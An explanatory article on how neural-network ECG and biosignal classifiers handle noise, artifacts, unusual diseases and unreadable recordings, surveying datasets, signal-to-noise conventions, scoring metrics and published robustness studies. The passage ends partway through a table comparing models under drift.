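# How learned medical signal models handle noise, unusual disease patterns and unreadable recordings

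## Medical signals, their artifacts and the models that read them

Hospitals, ambulances and wristwatches record the body's activity as signals, which are voltages, light intensities or sounds sampled many times a second. For decades, computer programs have read these signals using hand-written rules, such as comparing the width of a wave with a limit. Since the late 2010s, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks to read them, using large collections of recordings labelled by experts. Routine use also produces recordings unlike those in the collections. Some are noisy, some show diseases that the collections barely cover, and some are unreadable.

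### The electrocardiogram and three other signals

Most of this research concerns the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Every normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence of waves on the trace. A small bump, the P wave, marks the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the lower pumping chambers, activate, and the broader T wave marks their recovery. Each channel of an ECG, called a lead, records the voltage between a defined pair or group of electrodes and shows the heart from a different angle. A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, while a watch usually records one.

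Clinicians read a trace for rhythm (the timing of the beats) and morphology (the shape of the waves). Atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, affects both, making the gaps between QRS complexes erratic and the P waves disappear. A heart attack may leave the timing unchanged but raise the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, by a tenth or two of a millivolt. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, list the other features that clinicians check, including the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex) and the QRS width. What counts as signal depends on the task. Wolf, Rahlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible benchmark of QRS detection algorithms across diverse ECG datasets*, point out that programs that only locate heartbeats treat the P and T waves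 as interference to suppress.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Neurologists use it to find seizures and to stage sleep. Its voltages are tens of microvolts, far below the ECG's typical millivolt, and it has no repeating template like the heartbeat. A blink or a clenched jaw can produce voltages large enough to obscure it.

A light and a sensor against the skin record the optical pulse signal, or photoplethysmogram. Blood absorbs light, so the sensor's reading changes with each pulse and traces a wave with a steep rise, a slower fall and often a small notch as the aortic valve closes. According to *Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications* (Park, Seok and colleagues, 2022), most of the signal's energy lies within the first three harmonics of the pulse, which at 70 beats a minute means below about 3.5 Hz. A swinging arm moves at similar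 frequencies. The signal shows when each beat arrives at the finger or wrist, but it contains no P wave or QRS complex.

A microphone or digital stethoscope on the chest records heart sounds. The two main sounds occur as the heart valves close, and turbulent blood flow adds murmurs between them. Noise from speech, breathing and the stethoscope rubbing against skin or clothing overlaps with all of these.

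### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is a part of the signal that does not come from the organ being measured. The ECG is easy to disturb because it is weak. *Vertically Aligned Nanopillar Electrodes*, a review of electrode design, gives its amplitude as 10 microvolts to 4 millivolts.

| Component | Frequency |
|---|---|
| ECG, standard recording band | 0.05–150 Hz, most energy below 40 Hz |
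| T wave, fundamental | 1–2 Hz |
| QRS complex, fundamental | about 10 Hz |
| Baseline wander | mostly below 1 Hz |
| Electrode motion | 1–10 Hz |
| Mains interference | 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country |
| Muscle activity | from 5 or 10 Hz to well above the ECG |
| Lost contact | no band of its own: a flat line, jumps or hum |

The figures for the recording band come from *Vertically Aligned Nanopillar Electrodes*, and those for mains interference from *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*.

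Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace, caused by breathing and by changes where the electrode meets the skin. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework*, a paper on locating noise in single-lead ECGs, leaves it out, arguing that such slow drift doesn't change the shape of the waves. However, *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* warns that severe wander can distort the ST segment and lead to a false diagnosis of a heart attack. The second view is safer for any model that relies on wave shape, because the ST segment is itself a slow feature. Traditional analogue filters that cut everything below 0.5 Hz steady the trace but can also shift the ST segment. Newer digital filters largely avoid this.

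Mains interference occupies one known frequency, so it is the easiest artifact to remove. Muscle noise is harder, and published ranges for it differ widely. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* gives 10 to 230 Hz, and *Sleep Apnea Detection Based on Multi-Scale Residual Network* gives 5 to 2,000 Hz. Much of that disagreement lies above 150 Hz, where a standard ECG recorder keeps little. Within the recorded band, muscle noise overlaps the QRS complex. A filter that removes everything above 40 Hz clears most of the noise but raises the point where the ST segment begins, while a 150 Hz cut-off preserves the waveform's shape but leaves much of the noise.

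Electrode motion is the most troublesome artifact. Stretching the skin changes its electrical impedance and produces large waves, which *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* places at 1 to 10 Hz, in the middle of the heartbeat's frequency band. These waves can look just like ectopic beats, which are extra beats that start outside the heart's normal pacemaker. When an electrode loses contact, the artifact replaces the heart's signal instead of adding to it as all the other artifacts do, so no filter can recover the signal.

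### Measuring how much noise there is

Researchers express noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(S / N)

Here S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, each additional 10 dB multiplies S/N by ten, and a negative value means the noise is stronger. The formula is standard, but there is no standard way to measure S and N.

Mean squared voltage is a poor measure of S for an ECG because the trace is nearly flat between beats, so a faster heart rate raises S even though no single beat is easier to see. PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, distributes a program that adds calibrated noise to clean ECGs. The program's manual page, PhysioNet's *nst*, bases S on the height of the QRS complex instead. The program measures the first 300 normal QRS complexes from peak to peak, drops the largest and smallest 5%,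 averages the rest, squares the result and divides by 8. For N, it cuts the noise into one-second pieces and measures how far the noise in each piece deviates from that piece's mean, which reduces the effect of slow drift.

For a QRS complex 1 mV tall, the signal power S is 0.125 mV². The noise then has a typical (root-mean-square) size of about 0.02 mV at 24 dB, 0.09 mV at 12 dB and 0.7 mV at −6 dB. A P wave is often only 0.1 to 0.2 mV high, so noise at 12 dB begins to obscure it, while the QRS complex is still much larger than the noise.

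In *Intra-subject covariates of QT variability indices*, Řehoř, Helánová and colleagues (2026) measured noise relative to the size of the whole cleaned trace. They estimated noise from the drift, the mains hum and the residue left after subtracting a representative beat. In 251 healthy volunteers, it rose from 5.5% lying down to 6.9% standing for women, and from 5.1% to 6.1% for men. A noise level of 5.5% corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB, but this is not equivalent to 25 dB from the PhysioNet program. For a trace with QRS complexes 1 mV tall and an overall root-mean-square size of 0.2 mV, the whole-trace method gives a ratio about 5 dB lower for the same noise. Two studies that both report results "at 10 dB" may therefore have tested quite different amounts of noise.

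The standard test material comes from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains 48 half-hour, two-channel recordings from 47 patients at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital, made between 1975 and 1979, with about 110,000 labelled beats (Moody and Mark, 2005). Two cardiologists reviewed each recording independently and settled their differences. The database makers picked 23 of the excerpts at random and 25 to include uncommon but important arrhythmias, so the database can't be used to estimate how common these are in ordinary patients. According to PhysioNet's directory of the records, the makers also dropped a randomly chosen segment if neither channel was good enough for human experts to read, so one of the field's oldest benchmarks has left out unreadable recordings from the start.

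In an ordinary noisy recording, it is hard to tell whether a program failed because of the noise or because of a difficult heartbeat. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* explains that adding measured noise to a clean recording separates the two causes, since the same program can analyse both versions. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, built for this purpose, has three half-hour noise recordings from physically active volunteers, one dominated by baseline wander, one by muscle activity and one by electrode motion. Its makers placed the electrodes on the limbs where the heart's signal did not show. They then added the electrode-motion noise to two clean MIT-BIH recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB, in two-minute stretches alternating with clean ones. The beat labels come from the clean originals, so the correct labels are known even where the noise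 makes the trace unreadable. A weakness is that all twelve test recordings come from just two originals.

### From ten seconds of signal to a probability

A typical hospital model takes in ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG at 500 samples a second, or 60,000 numbers. This format recurs in the studies that Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) tabulate in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*.

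The most common design is the convolutional network, which slides small filters of learned weights along the trace. Each filter produces a high number wherever the trace resembles its pattern, such as a steep upstroke. Further layers apply filters to those numbers and so respond to longer and more complex shapes. A transformer instead cuts the signal into short patches and computes, for every patch, a weighted combination of information from all the others, so a single layer can relate the first beat to the last. In both designs, the last layer produces one number per class and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities sum to 1 if only one diagnosis can be true, but are computed separately for each class if several can be true at once.

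Designers choose a model's classes before training. Unless they add classes for unlisted diseases and unreadable recordings, the model has no output for them, and it gives a probability for every class even when the recording is a flat line. Some systems therefore run a separate check for poor or unfamiliar signals before the model reads them.

PTB-XL is a common public source of labelled 12-lead ECGs for training models. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) introduced this collection of hospital recordings from 1989 to 1996. The current version (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) removes 38 duplicates and holds 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients. Its 71 labels cover diagnosis, wave shape and rhythm, but many studies use only the five broad diagnostic groups: normal, heart attack, ST/T change, conduction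 disturbance (delayed or blocked electrical activation) and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle).

For each recording, training compares the model's probability p with the reference label, the answer researchers use to score the model. The penalty is −log p if the condition is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many passes through the data. Wagner and colleagues divide PTB-XL into ten parts, keeping each patient's recordings in the same part. They recommend eight parts for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. For 26.3% of PTB-XL's recordings, no surviving record proves that a human checked the machine's reading behind the label. The test part contains none of these recordings.

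### How researchers score a model

A model's probability becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of sick cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

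Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings show AF, and a model flags 45 of them along with 95 healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Yet only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, a precision of 32%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, picks this up and comes to 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement p₀ is 0.90 here. Chance alone would give pₑ = 0.82, because nearly everyone is healthy, so kappa is only 0.43. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human readers.

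Accuracy can be misleading when a condition is rare. In one study that Chen and colleagues tabulate, a network for detecting severely weakened heart pumping reached 97.0% accuracy, with a sensitivity of 26.9% and a specificity of 97.4%. These figures imply that fewer than one person in a hundred had the condition. A program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate but would have detected no cases.

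When there are many classes, Wagner and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC for each class and averaging the scores with equal weight. Otherwise the result mostly reflects the most common conditions in the dataset. However, scores for rare classes are based on very few cases. For example, PTB-XL has 16 recordings of complete heart block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles, and that leaves one or two for a test set.

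### Three kinds of difficult input

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, distinguish two threats to a model on a wearable monitor: diseases absent from its training data, and noise so severe that the trace is unfit for analysis. In a third case, the recording is noisy but an expert can still read it.

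A noisy but readable recording still contains the answer, and the model should give it. A cardiologist who knows an unusual disease can also find the answer in a clean recording of it, but the model may have seen only a handful of examples or have no class for the disease. A recording is unreadable when an expert cannot identify the features needed to answer the question. A network might still extract useful information from it, but only a test against labels from another source, such as the clean original in the noise stress test, can show whether it does.

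For readability there is a concrete scale. Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020), in *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, recorded 15 people going about their daily lives, in 18 single-lead recordings of at least 24 hours each. Three ECG experts graded the signal and agreed on a consensus:

- **Class 1:** the P wave, QRS complex and T wave are all clear, and a reader can reliably mark where each begins and ends.
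- **Class 2:** noise hides those boundaries, but the QRS complexes remain reliably detectable.
- **Class 3:** even the QRS complexes are unreliable, and the signal is unfit for any analysis.

The experts graded three recordings in full and only selected parts of the rest, which included five that the team added to get more noise. The share of class 3 labels therefore can't be used to estimate how often wearable recordings fail.

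Whether a Class 2 trace is readable depends on the question. A reader can measure the heart rate and see whether the beats come regularly, but cannot measure the PR interval or reliably judge the ST segment. For AF, the irregular timing is visible, but the reader cannot tell whether the P waves are missing or hidden.

The scale does not account for unusual disease, so a flawless class 1 trace may show a condition that the model has never been trained on.

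PTB-XL is relatively clean. A technical expert reviewed the whole collection and left 77.01% of the recordings without any quality flag. Steady noise affected 14.94%, baseline drift 7.36%, bursts of noise 2.81% and electrode problems 0.14%, or about 30 recordings. A model trained on it sees many mildly noisy recordings and probably very few unreadable ones.

The threshold for calling a recording unreadable is also partly a convention. Ibrahim and colleagues count a ten-second window as unfit if at least one second of it falls in class 3. At 70 beats a minute, the other nine seconds could contain ten readable beats, enough to measure heart rate and often to judge rhythm.

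## Why moderate noise often changes little

Moderate noise often leaves a model's answer unchanged for four reasons. The recording may still contain more readable beats than the model needs. Much of the noise lies outside the heartbeat's frequency band, where a filter can remove it. Many diagnoses depend on features far larger than the noise. A network trained on deliberately corrupted recordings learns to rely on features that survive the corruption.

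### Filtering

A band-pass filter suppresses frequencies outside a chosen range. A filter that passes 0.5 to 40 Hz, where most of the ECG's energy lies, removes most of the drift, the mains hum and the upper part of the muscle noise, and leaves the QRS complex almost unchanged. Software can run such a filter forwards and then backwards over a stored trace so the delays from the two passes cancel. This avoids most of the ST shift that analogue filters with the same lower limit produce.

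Every filter also removes some signal. Yanık (2026), in *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis*, measured how much on the 2,158 PTB-XL test recordings that have a diagnostic label, by comparing a typical beat in each lead before and after filtering. The 0.5–40 Hz filter moved the ST level by 0.05 mV or more in only 1.9% of the lead traces. Clinicians usually look for a deviation of 0.1 mV. The filter changed the height of the R wave, the tall upward spike of the QRS complex, by a median of 3.4%. Raising the lower limit to 1 Hz increased the share of traces with an ST shift of at least 0.05 mV to 14.3%, and lowering the upper limit to 20 Hz increased the median change in R-wave height to 27.6%.

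Yanık also ran a diagnostic network on differently filtered copies of the same validation recordings. Its AUROC was 0.9263 with no filter, 0.9274 with the 0.5–40 Hz filter, 0.9245 with the 1 Hz lower limit and 0.9208 with the 20 Hz upper limit. On ordinary hospital recordings, then, a gentle filter makes almost no difference, and an aggressive one does more harm than the noise it removes. These recordings were sampled at 100 Hz and cannot represent frequencies above 50 Hz, so the study does not show how much a 40 Hz cut-off would harm a model that reads the 500 Hz version.

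### Repetition across beats and leads

When noise and a heartbeat occupy the same frequencies, a filter cannot separate them, but comparing successive beats can, because the heartbeat repeats and the noise usually does not.

Suppose two conditions differ by D millivolts at one point in the beat, such as the level of the ST segment. A single measurement there equals the true level plus noise with standard deviation s. Now line up N beats on their QRS complexes and average them. The wave stays the same. The noise shrinks, because the variances of independent errors add: the sum of N errors has variance Ns², so their average has variance s²/N and standard deviation s/√N. The separation between the two conditions, counted in standard deviations of the averaged noise, is

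d = D / (s/√N) = D√N / s

If the two conditions are equally likely, the best threshold lies halfway between them. An error then needs the averaged noise to push the measurement more than D/2, or d/2 standard deviations, in the wrong direction. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise this happens with probability

error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

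If the difference and the noise are both 0.1 mV (D = s = 0.1 mV), one beat gives d = 1 and an error of about 31%. Nine beats, roughly ten seconds of recording at a slow resting heart rate, give d = 3 and an error of 7%. Sixteen beats give d = 4 and 2%. For a trace with QRS complexes 1 mV tall and an overall root-mean-square size of 0.2 mV, this much noise corresponds to 6 dB against the whole trace, or 11 dB as PhysioNet's program calculates it. A human reader would call the trace noisy, but it still contains the information needed to detect the difference.

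With noise of 1 mV, nine beats give d = 0.3 and an error of about 44%, close to the 50% expected when a recording holds no information. Averaging more beats is a poor remedy at this noise level. An error of 5% requires N = (3.29 s/D)² beats, which is 11 beats at 0.1 mV of noise but about 1,080 at 1 mV. Recording that many takes about 15 minutes at 70 beats a minute, and the patient's ST segment would have to stay constant throughout.

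The derivation assumes that the noise in one beat is independent of the noise in the next. If the errors instead have a correlation of ρ between beats, the variance of the average is

s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

and this never falls below ρs², however many beats there are. With ρ = 0.2 in the example above, nine beats leave an error of 18% instead of 7%, and an endless recording would still leave 13%. The derivation also assumes accurate alignment. If noise shifts the detected position of each QRS complex, averaging smears the narrow waves. And the difference D has to be present in every beat, so repetition does nothing for a single extra beat that occurs once in the recording.

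Leads provide a second kind of repetition, but the six limb leads are arithmetic combinations of two measured voltages, so a 12-lead ECG has only eight independent channels. One loose arm electrode also disturbs several leads at once.

Many networks do something similar to this averaging without performing it explicitly. In Yanık's network, the final layers average each filter's response over all ten seconds before computing the probabilities, so a response that recurs in every beat counts for more than a single response to a burst of noise.

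### Large features

The formula also shows why rhythm is much easier to recover than shape. A QRS complex stands about 1 mV above the flat part of the trace. With 0.1 mV of noise, a single sample at its peak has d = 10, and the chance of mistaking it for baseline is about one in 3.5 million. A P wave 0.1 mV high has d = 1 at the same noise level. A model that needs only the times of the QRS complexes can therefore tolerate noise that hides the P waves.

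AF detectors are in this position because the irregular gaps between beats carry most of the evidence. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework*, built a network called DCGCNet with one branch of short filters for rhythm and another of longer filters for shape. On a Chinese collection of 12-lead ECGs, removing the rhythm branch lowered its AUROC for AF from 0.9998 to 0.9823, while removing the shape branch lowered it only to 0.9986. Both branches receive the full signal, so this suggests but doesn't prove that the network relies mainly on timing. The team also added baseline wander, mains hum and muscle noise to the test recordings, and at about 10 dB the AUROC dropped only marginally. The network had already trained on drift and broadband random noise at that strength and well beyond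 it, but not on mains hum or recorded muscle noise.

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how noise affects the labelling of individual beats. Its system combines a language model with signal-processing tools and labels each beat as normal, an extra beat from above the ventricles, an extra beat from the ventricles, or a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat. The noise test used 400 ten-second segments of the MIT-BIH database, containing 5,374 beats and chosen so that three quarters of the segments had abnormal beats. Li, Fang and colleagues added either Gaussian noise or baseline wander at four strengths, set relative to each segment's power. The table gives the share of beats labelled correctly and, for Gaussian noise, the macro-F1, the plain average of the four classes' F1 scores.

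| Added noise | Correct beats, Gaussian noise | Macro-F1, Gaussian noise | Correct beats, baseline wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 0.561 | 84.8% |
| 24 dB | 84.6% | 0.553 | 84.8% |
| 18 dB | 84.9% | 0.564 | 84.7% |
| 12 dB | 84.1% | 0.541 | 84.4% |
| 6 dB | 82.0% | 0.487 | 84.3% |

Accuracy under Gaussian noise stays flat down to 12 dB, and the slight rise at 18 dB gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Baseline wander has almost no effect because the system subtracts a smoothed baseline before it analyzes the trace. At 6 dB, the loss occurs where the size argument predicts. The F1 score for normal beats drops from 0.916 to 0.899, while the score for ventricular beats, whose classification depends on the width and shape of the QRS complex, drops from 0.848 to 0.755.

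Part of this stability comes from the design of the test. The experimenters kept the positions of the QRS complexes, and the gaps between them, at their values from the clean recording to separate the effect of noise on beat shape from its effect on beat detection. In a real recording, noise can disturb both shape and detection. In a separate test of detection errors, moving a detected beat by 6 to 30 samples (17 to 83 milliseconds) lowered the F1 score for supraventricular beats by 0.256. Inserting one false beat lowered the score for the genuine supraventricular beats around it by 0.302, and the system labeled 63% of the false beats abnormal. Timing is robust evidence only as long as the noise does not look like a QRS complex. Gaussian noise rarely does, but electrode-motion noise, which the noise test did not include, often does.

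### Training with added noise

Noise augmentation means adding artificial or recorded noise to a training recording and keeping its label. The noise usually changes on every pass, so the network trains on the same ECG with different corruption each time. The training loss stays high if the network relies on fine detail that the noise hides, and falls if it relies on features that remain visible. Adjusting the weights to reduce the loss therefore makes the network rely more on the visible features.

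Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, filtered 2,678 recordings that showed either AF, ST depression or a normal heart, then made noisy copies at 5 to 10 dB with recordings from PhysioNet's noise stress test. They converted one lead into two kinds of image and trained an image network on each. On clean data, the F1 scores were 0.70 for one kind of image and 0.79 for the other. When networks trained on clean images were tested on noisy ones, the F1 score fell by as much as 0.18. It fell by less than 0.05 when networks trained on noisy images were tested on clean ones, so training on noise did little harm even when the test images had none.

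*TolerantECG*, a more recent system, takes the idea much further. It is a foundation model, meaning a network first trained on a very large general collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. During the first stage, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave one copy of the network ECGs with noise at least as strong as the signal (−10 to 0 dB) and gave another copy clean or lightly filtered versions. They trained the first copy to produce the same output as the second. They also blanked out leads at random.

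They then adapted the model to PTB-XL and tested it on corrupted copies of the test recordings. Across all 71 labels, the AUROC was 0.915 on the originals, 0.912 with noise, 0.903 with missing leads and 0.893 with both. With noise, the AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.957 for the rhythm labels and from 0.884 to 0.865 for the labels that describe wave shape, so even a network trained to handle noise lost more on shape than on rhythm.

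These scores are surprisingly good for noise at 0 dB and below, largely because of how the test was designed. The team added noise to each lead with a probability of one half, so a typical recording kept about six clean leads, and the limb leads partly duplicate each other. The test noise came from the same recordings as the training noise and covered the same range of strengths. Because there was only half an hour of each noise type, the network may have learned to recognize those particular recordings as well as noise in general. Venton and colleagues also drew training and test noise from the same half-hour recordings. Neither study shows how its network would handle an artifact missing from its training noise.

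### Fifteen noise tests on one network

Yanık's main experiment addresses that question more directly. It began from the reasonable idea that a system should filter only bad recordings, much as the body corrects a disturbance only when there is one. Yanık wrote down the design and the planned comparisons before looking at the test data.

The diagnostic network, a small convolutional model with about 306,000 weights, assigned PTB-XL recordings to the five broad diagnostic groups. Its training included mild corruption: weak Gaussian noise in 60% of cases, slow artificial drift in 45% and randomly blanked leads in 20%. Yanık then froze the weights, so that every way of preparing the signal was tested on the same network, and averaged the outputs of three separately trained copies.

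In the adaptive version, a separate program computed 88 measures of signal quality, such as the share of the power at drift frequencies and the length of flat stretches, and sorted each recording into a high, middle or low tier. An automated search considered six ways of preparing the signal for each tier and chose the 0.5–40 Hz filter for the low tier and no filter for the other two. The comparison version applied the same filter to every recording.

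Fifteen tests added noise to the test recordings: artificial drift at three strengths, artificial muscle noise at 20, 10 and 5 dB, and recorded drift, recorded muscle noise and recorded electrode motion, each at 12, 6 and 0 dB. The AUROCs on the original recordings and at the harshest level of each type of noise were as follows.

| Added noise | No filter | 0.5–40 Hz filter on every recording |
|---|---|---|
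| None | 0.9219 | 0.9231 |
| Artificial drift, strongest level | 0.9178 | 0.9232 |
| Artificial muscle noise, 5 dB | 0.9178 | 0.9201 |
| Recorded drift, 0 dB | 0.9145 | within 0.001 of 0.9231 |
| Recorded muscle noise, 0 dB | 0.9123 | 0.9180 |
| Recorded electrode motion, 0 dB | 0.8999 | 0.9011 |

The adaptive version scored 0.9225 on the original recordings, against 0.9231 for the fixed filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It did not beat the fixed filter's AUROC by more than 0.0001 in any of the fifteen noise tests. Both were clearly better than no filter under strong drift.

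The tie occurred because the gentle filter does not harm clean recordings. It changed the AUROC by 0.0000 in the high-quality tier, +0.0016 in the middle one and +0.0021 in the low one, so leaving the good recordings unfiltered gained nothing. The quality check was also too strict. Yanık had set its boundaries on ordinary recordings, and under even the mildest muscle noise it placed 99–100% of recordings in the low tier. With new boundaries set on a mixture of clean and noisy recordings, it placed only 4% there at 20 dB, but the AUROC still improved by no more than 0.0004. Computing the quality measures and tier took 0.96 milliseconds per recording, more than three times as long as the filtering it was meant to avoid.

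Yanık credits the 40 Hz cut-off with removing most of the muscle noise. That seems unlikely for the artificial muscle noise, which lay between 20 and 45 Hz, because the filter lets most of that range through. Even without the filter, the network lost only 0.004 at 5 dB. Redundancy and training explain the small loss better than the filter does.

Small changes in AUROC can also understate the harm. With the fixed filter, recorded electrode motion at 0 dB lowered the AUROC from 0.9231 to 0.9011. This means the share of positive–negative pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order rose from 7.7% to 9.9%, an increase of more than a quarter. The five groups are also broad enough that they can hide differences between specific diagnoses. Under the strongest artificial drift, the unfiltered network fell behind the adaptive version by 0.007 for heart attacks in the lower wall, 0.009 for delayed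 or blocked conduction from atria to ventricles, and 0.032 for thickening of the right ventricle, although only 12 test recordings showed the last of these.

The recorded noise is a fairer test than in *TolerantECG* because this network had never trained on it. But Yanık chose a separate random stretch of noise for each lead, which makes the leads' errors nearly independent. The repetition argument depends on this near-independence. A real arm movement disturbs several leads at once, so the tests are easier than clinical conditions in this respect.

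### Recordings that hospitals labelled as poor

Instead of adding noise, McKeen, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *ECG-FM*, tested a foundation model of 90.9 million weights on ECGs that included naturally poor recordings. They trained it on public ECGs without labels, blanking each lead half the time, then adapted and tested it on a private collection of 622,000 ECGs from two Toronto hospitals. They kept the 12.8% of these labelled as poor quality (12.4% in the test set) because cardiologists often interpreted such recordings anyway. The model performed well across many labels, and the team concludes that it is resilient even to low-quality recordings.

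That conclusion goes further than an overall score can support, and the article's main text gives no separate score for the poor recordings. If 12.4% of both the sick and the healthy recordings are poor, only 1.5% of the sick–healthy pairs used to compute the AUROC consist of two poor recordings. McKeen and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.996 for AF. On a test set with these proportions, the AUROC among the poor recordings alone could be as low as 0.74 if every error fell in those pairs, though it is probably much higher.

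The reference labels are also a problem, because they come from cardiologists who corrected a computer's reading of the same trace. Where noise hid a P wave from the cardiologist, it also hid it from the model, so the two can agree on a wrong answer. The team also removed recordings in which any lead was constant, which excludes some of the worst contact failures. The test therefore covers recordings that hospitals called poor but cardiologists still read. The model's good scores on these recordings are consistent with moderate noise changing little, but they are not evidence about unreadable ones.

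## Noise that does change the answer

Filtering and repetition protect a model only against noise that differs from the heartbeat in frequency or changes from beat to beat. A moving electrode can produce a wave that looks like a beat, a brief burst of noise can make a regular rhythm look irregular, and a loose electrode removes the signal. Training on noisy recordings helps mainly with the kinds of noise in those recordings.

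### Electrode motion

The usual 0.5–40 Hz filter lets electrode motion through, because most of it lies between 1 and 10 Hz. Noise from a poorly attached electrode, which *ASCNet-ECG* (2023) places at about 1 Hz, also passes. Electrode motion can resemble an extra beat from the ventricles. Half a cycle at 4 Hz lasts 125 milliseconds, about as long as the wide QRS complex of such a beat, and a moving electrode can easily make the wave as tall. *A Tiny Transformer for Low-Power Arrhythmia Classification on Microcontrollers* (2024) concentrates on electrode motion for this reason. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) counts a stretch of ECG as noisy only if it contains motion or large muscle artifacts, because these two survive standard filters and hide the QRS peaks.

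Direct comparisons mostly agree. In Yanık's tests, electrode motion did the most harm of the three recorded noises at 0 dB. Venton and colleagues also found that motion did more harm than drift to networks that read one of their two kinds of image. This is weaker evidence because the method that produces those images already cancels drift, and some recordings were too short to contain much of it.

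### False beats and false atrial fibrillation

AF detectors tolerate a lot of noise as long as it doesn't change where the beats appear to be. In *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections*, Halvaei, Svennberg and colleagues (2021) studied noise that does change this. Their data came from StrokeStop, a Swedish screening study in which people aged 75 or 76 recorded 30-second, single-lead ECGs with a handheld device. Participants made an average of 26 recordings each over two weeks.

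Their AF detector uses only the timing of heartbeats. The basic version takes a window of eight consecutive gaps between beats, compares every pair of gaps, and counts the pairs that differ by more than 7% of the median gap. If enough pairs differ by that much, the window counts as irregular. The program reports AF if at least a third of the windows in the recording are irregular.

Suppose a heart beats exactly once a second, so every gap between beats is 1,000 milliseconds and none of the 28 pairs of gaps in a window differ. A burst of noise then triggers one false beat, which splits a gap into 400 and 600 milliseconds, and now 13 of the 28 pairs differ. A second false beat that splits another gap into 300 and 700 raises the count to 22. A third, giving 200 and 800, raises it to 27, about what a fibrillating heart would produce. Repetition does not protect against this error, because the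 detector counts each false beat as more evidence of fibrillation.

Halvaei and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify each detected beat as a heartbeat or noise. They applied it to 5,586 recordings that commercial software had flagged as irregular. Experts had labelled 237 of these as atrial fibrillation (AF). In 2,693 of the recordings, the network marked at least 5% of the detected beats as false. Discarding those beats before AF detection lowered the false positive rate from 87.5% to 65.0%, while sensitivity stayed at 99.0%. In one test split, the number of recordings that needed expert review fell from 2,511 to 1,913, and the detector found 106 of the 107 AF recordings with or without this step.

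In that split, about a quarter of the false alarms disappeared. The rest came from noise that the network missed or from real irregularities, such as runs of extra beats. Both rates apply only to recordings that software had already flagged, so the false positive rate across all screening recordings would be far lower. The gain was smaller on a separate public collection, where the false positive rate fell from 83.0% to 70.1% and sensitivity fell from 98.7% to 98.0%.

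### Drift that the training data left out

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* how much damage drift does when it isn't filtered out, although filtering it is easy. They compared ten models on three public collections of 12-lead ECGs, including PTB-XL. One was their own network, also called TRACE, which sorts its internal measurements into separate groups for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction. Each disease diagnosis then uses only one group.

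Jia and colleagues passed all recordings through a 0.5 Hz filter and scaled each lead to a standard deviation of 1. They then corrupted the test recordings with random noise, with drift, or by setting two randomly chosen leads to zero. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB. The drift was a 0.2 Hz wave with an amplitude of 1, a ratio of about 3 dB. They kept the decision thresholds that worked best on clean validation data. The table gives the macro-F1 on PTB-XL, in percent, ordered by the result under drift.

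| Model | How it learned | Clean | Random noise | Drift | Two leads blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | first on over 10 million other ECGs | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| MAE | first by filling in hidden parts of ECGs | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| SimCLR | first by matching altered copies of an ECG | 67.7 | 67.7 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| TRACE | from labels, while also reconstructing the ECG | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
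| Transformer1D | from labels | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 66.2 |
| Inception1D | from labels | 71.9 | 70.9 | 45.8 | 63.5 |
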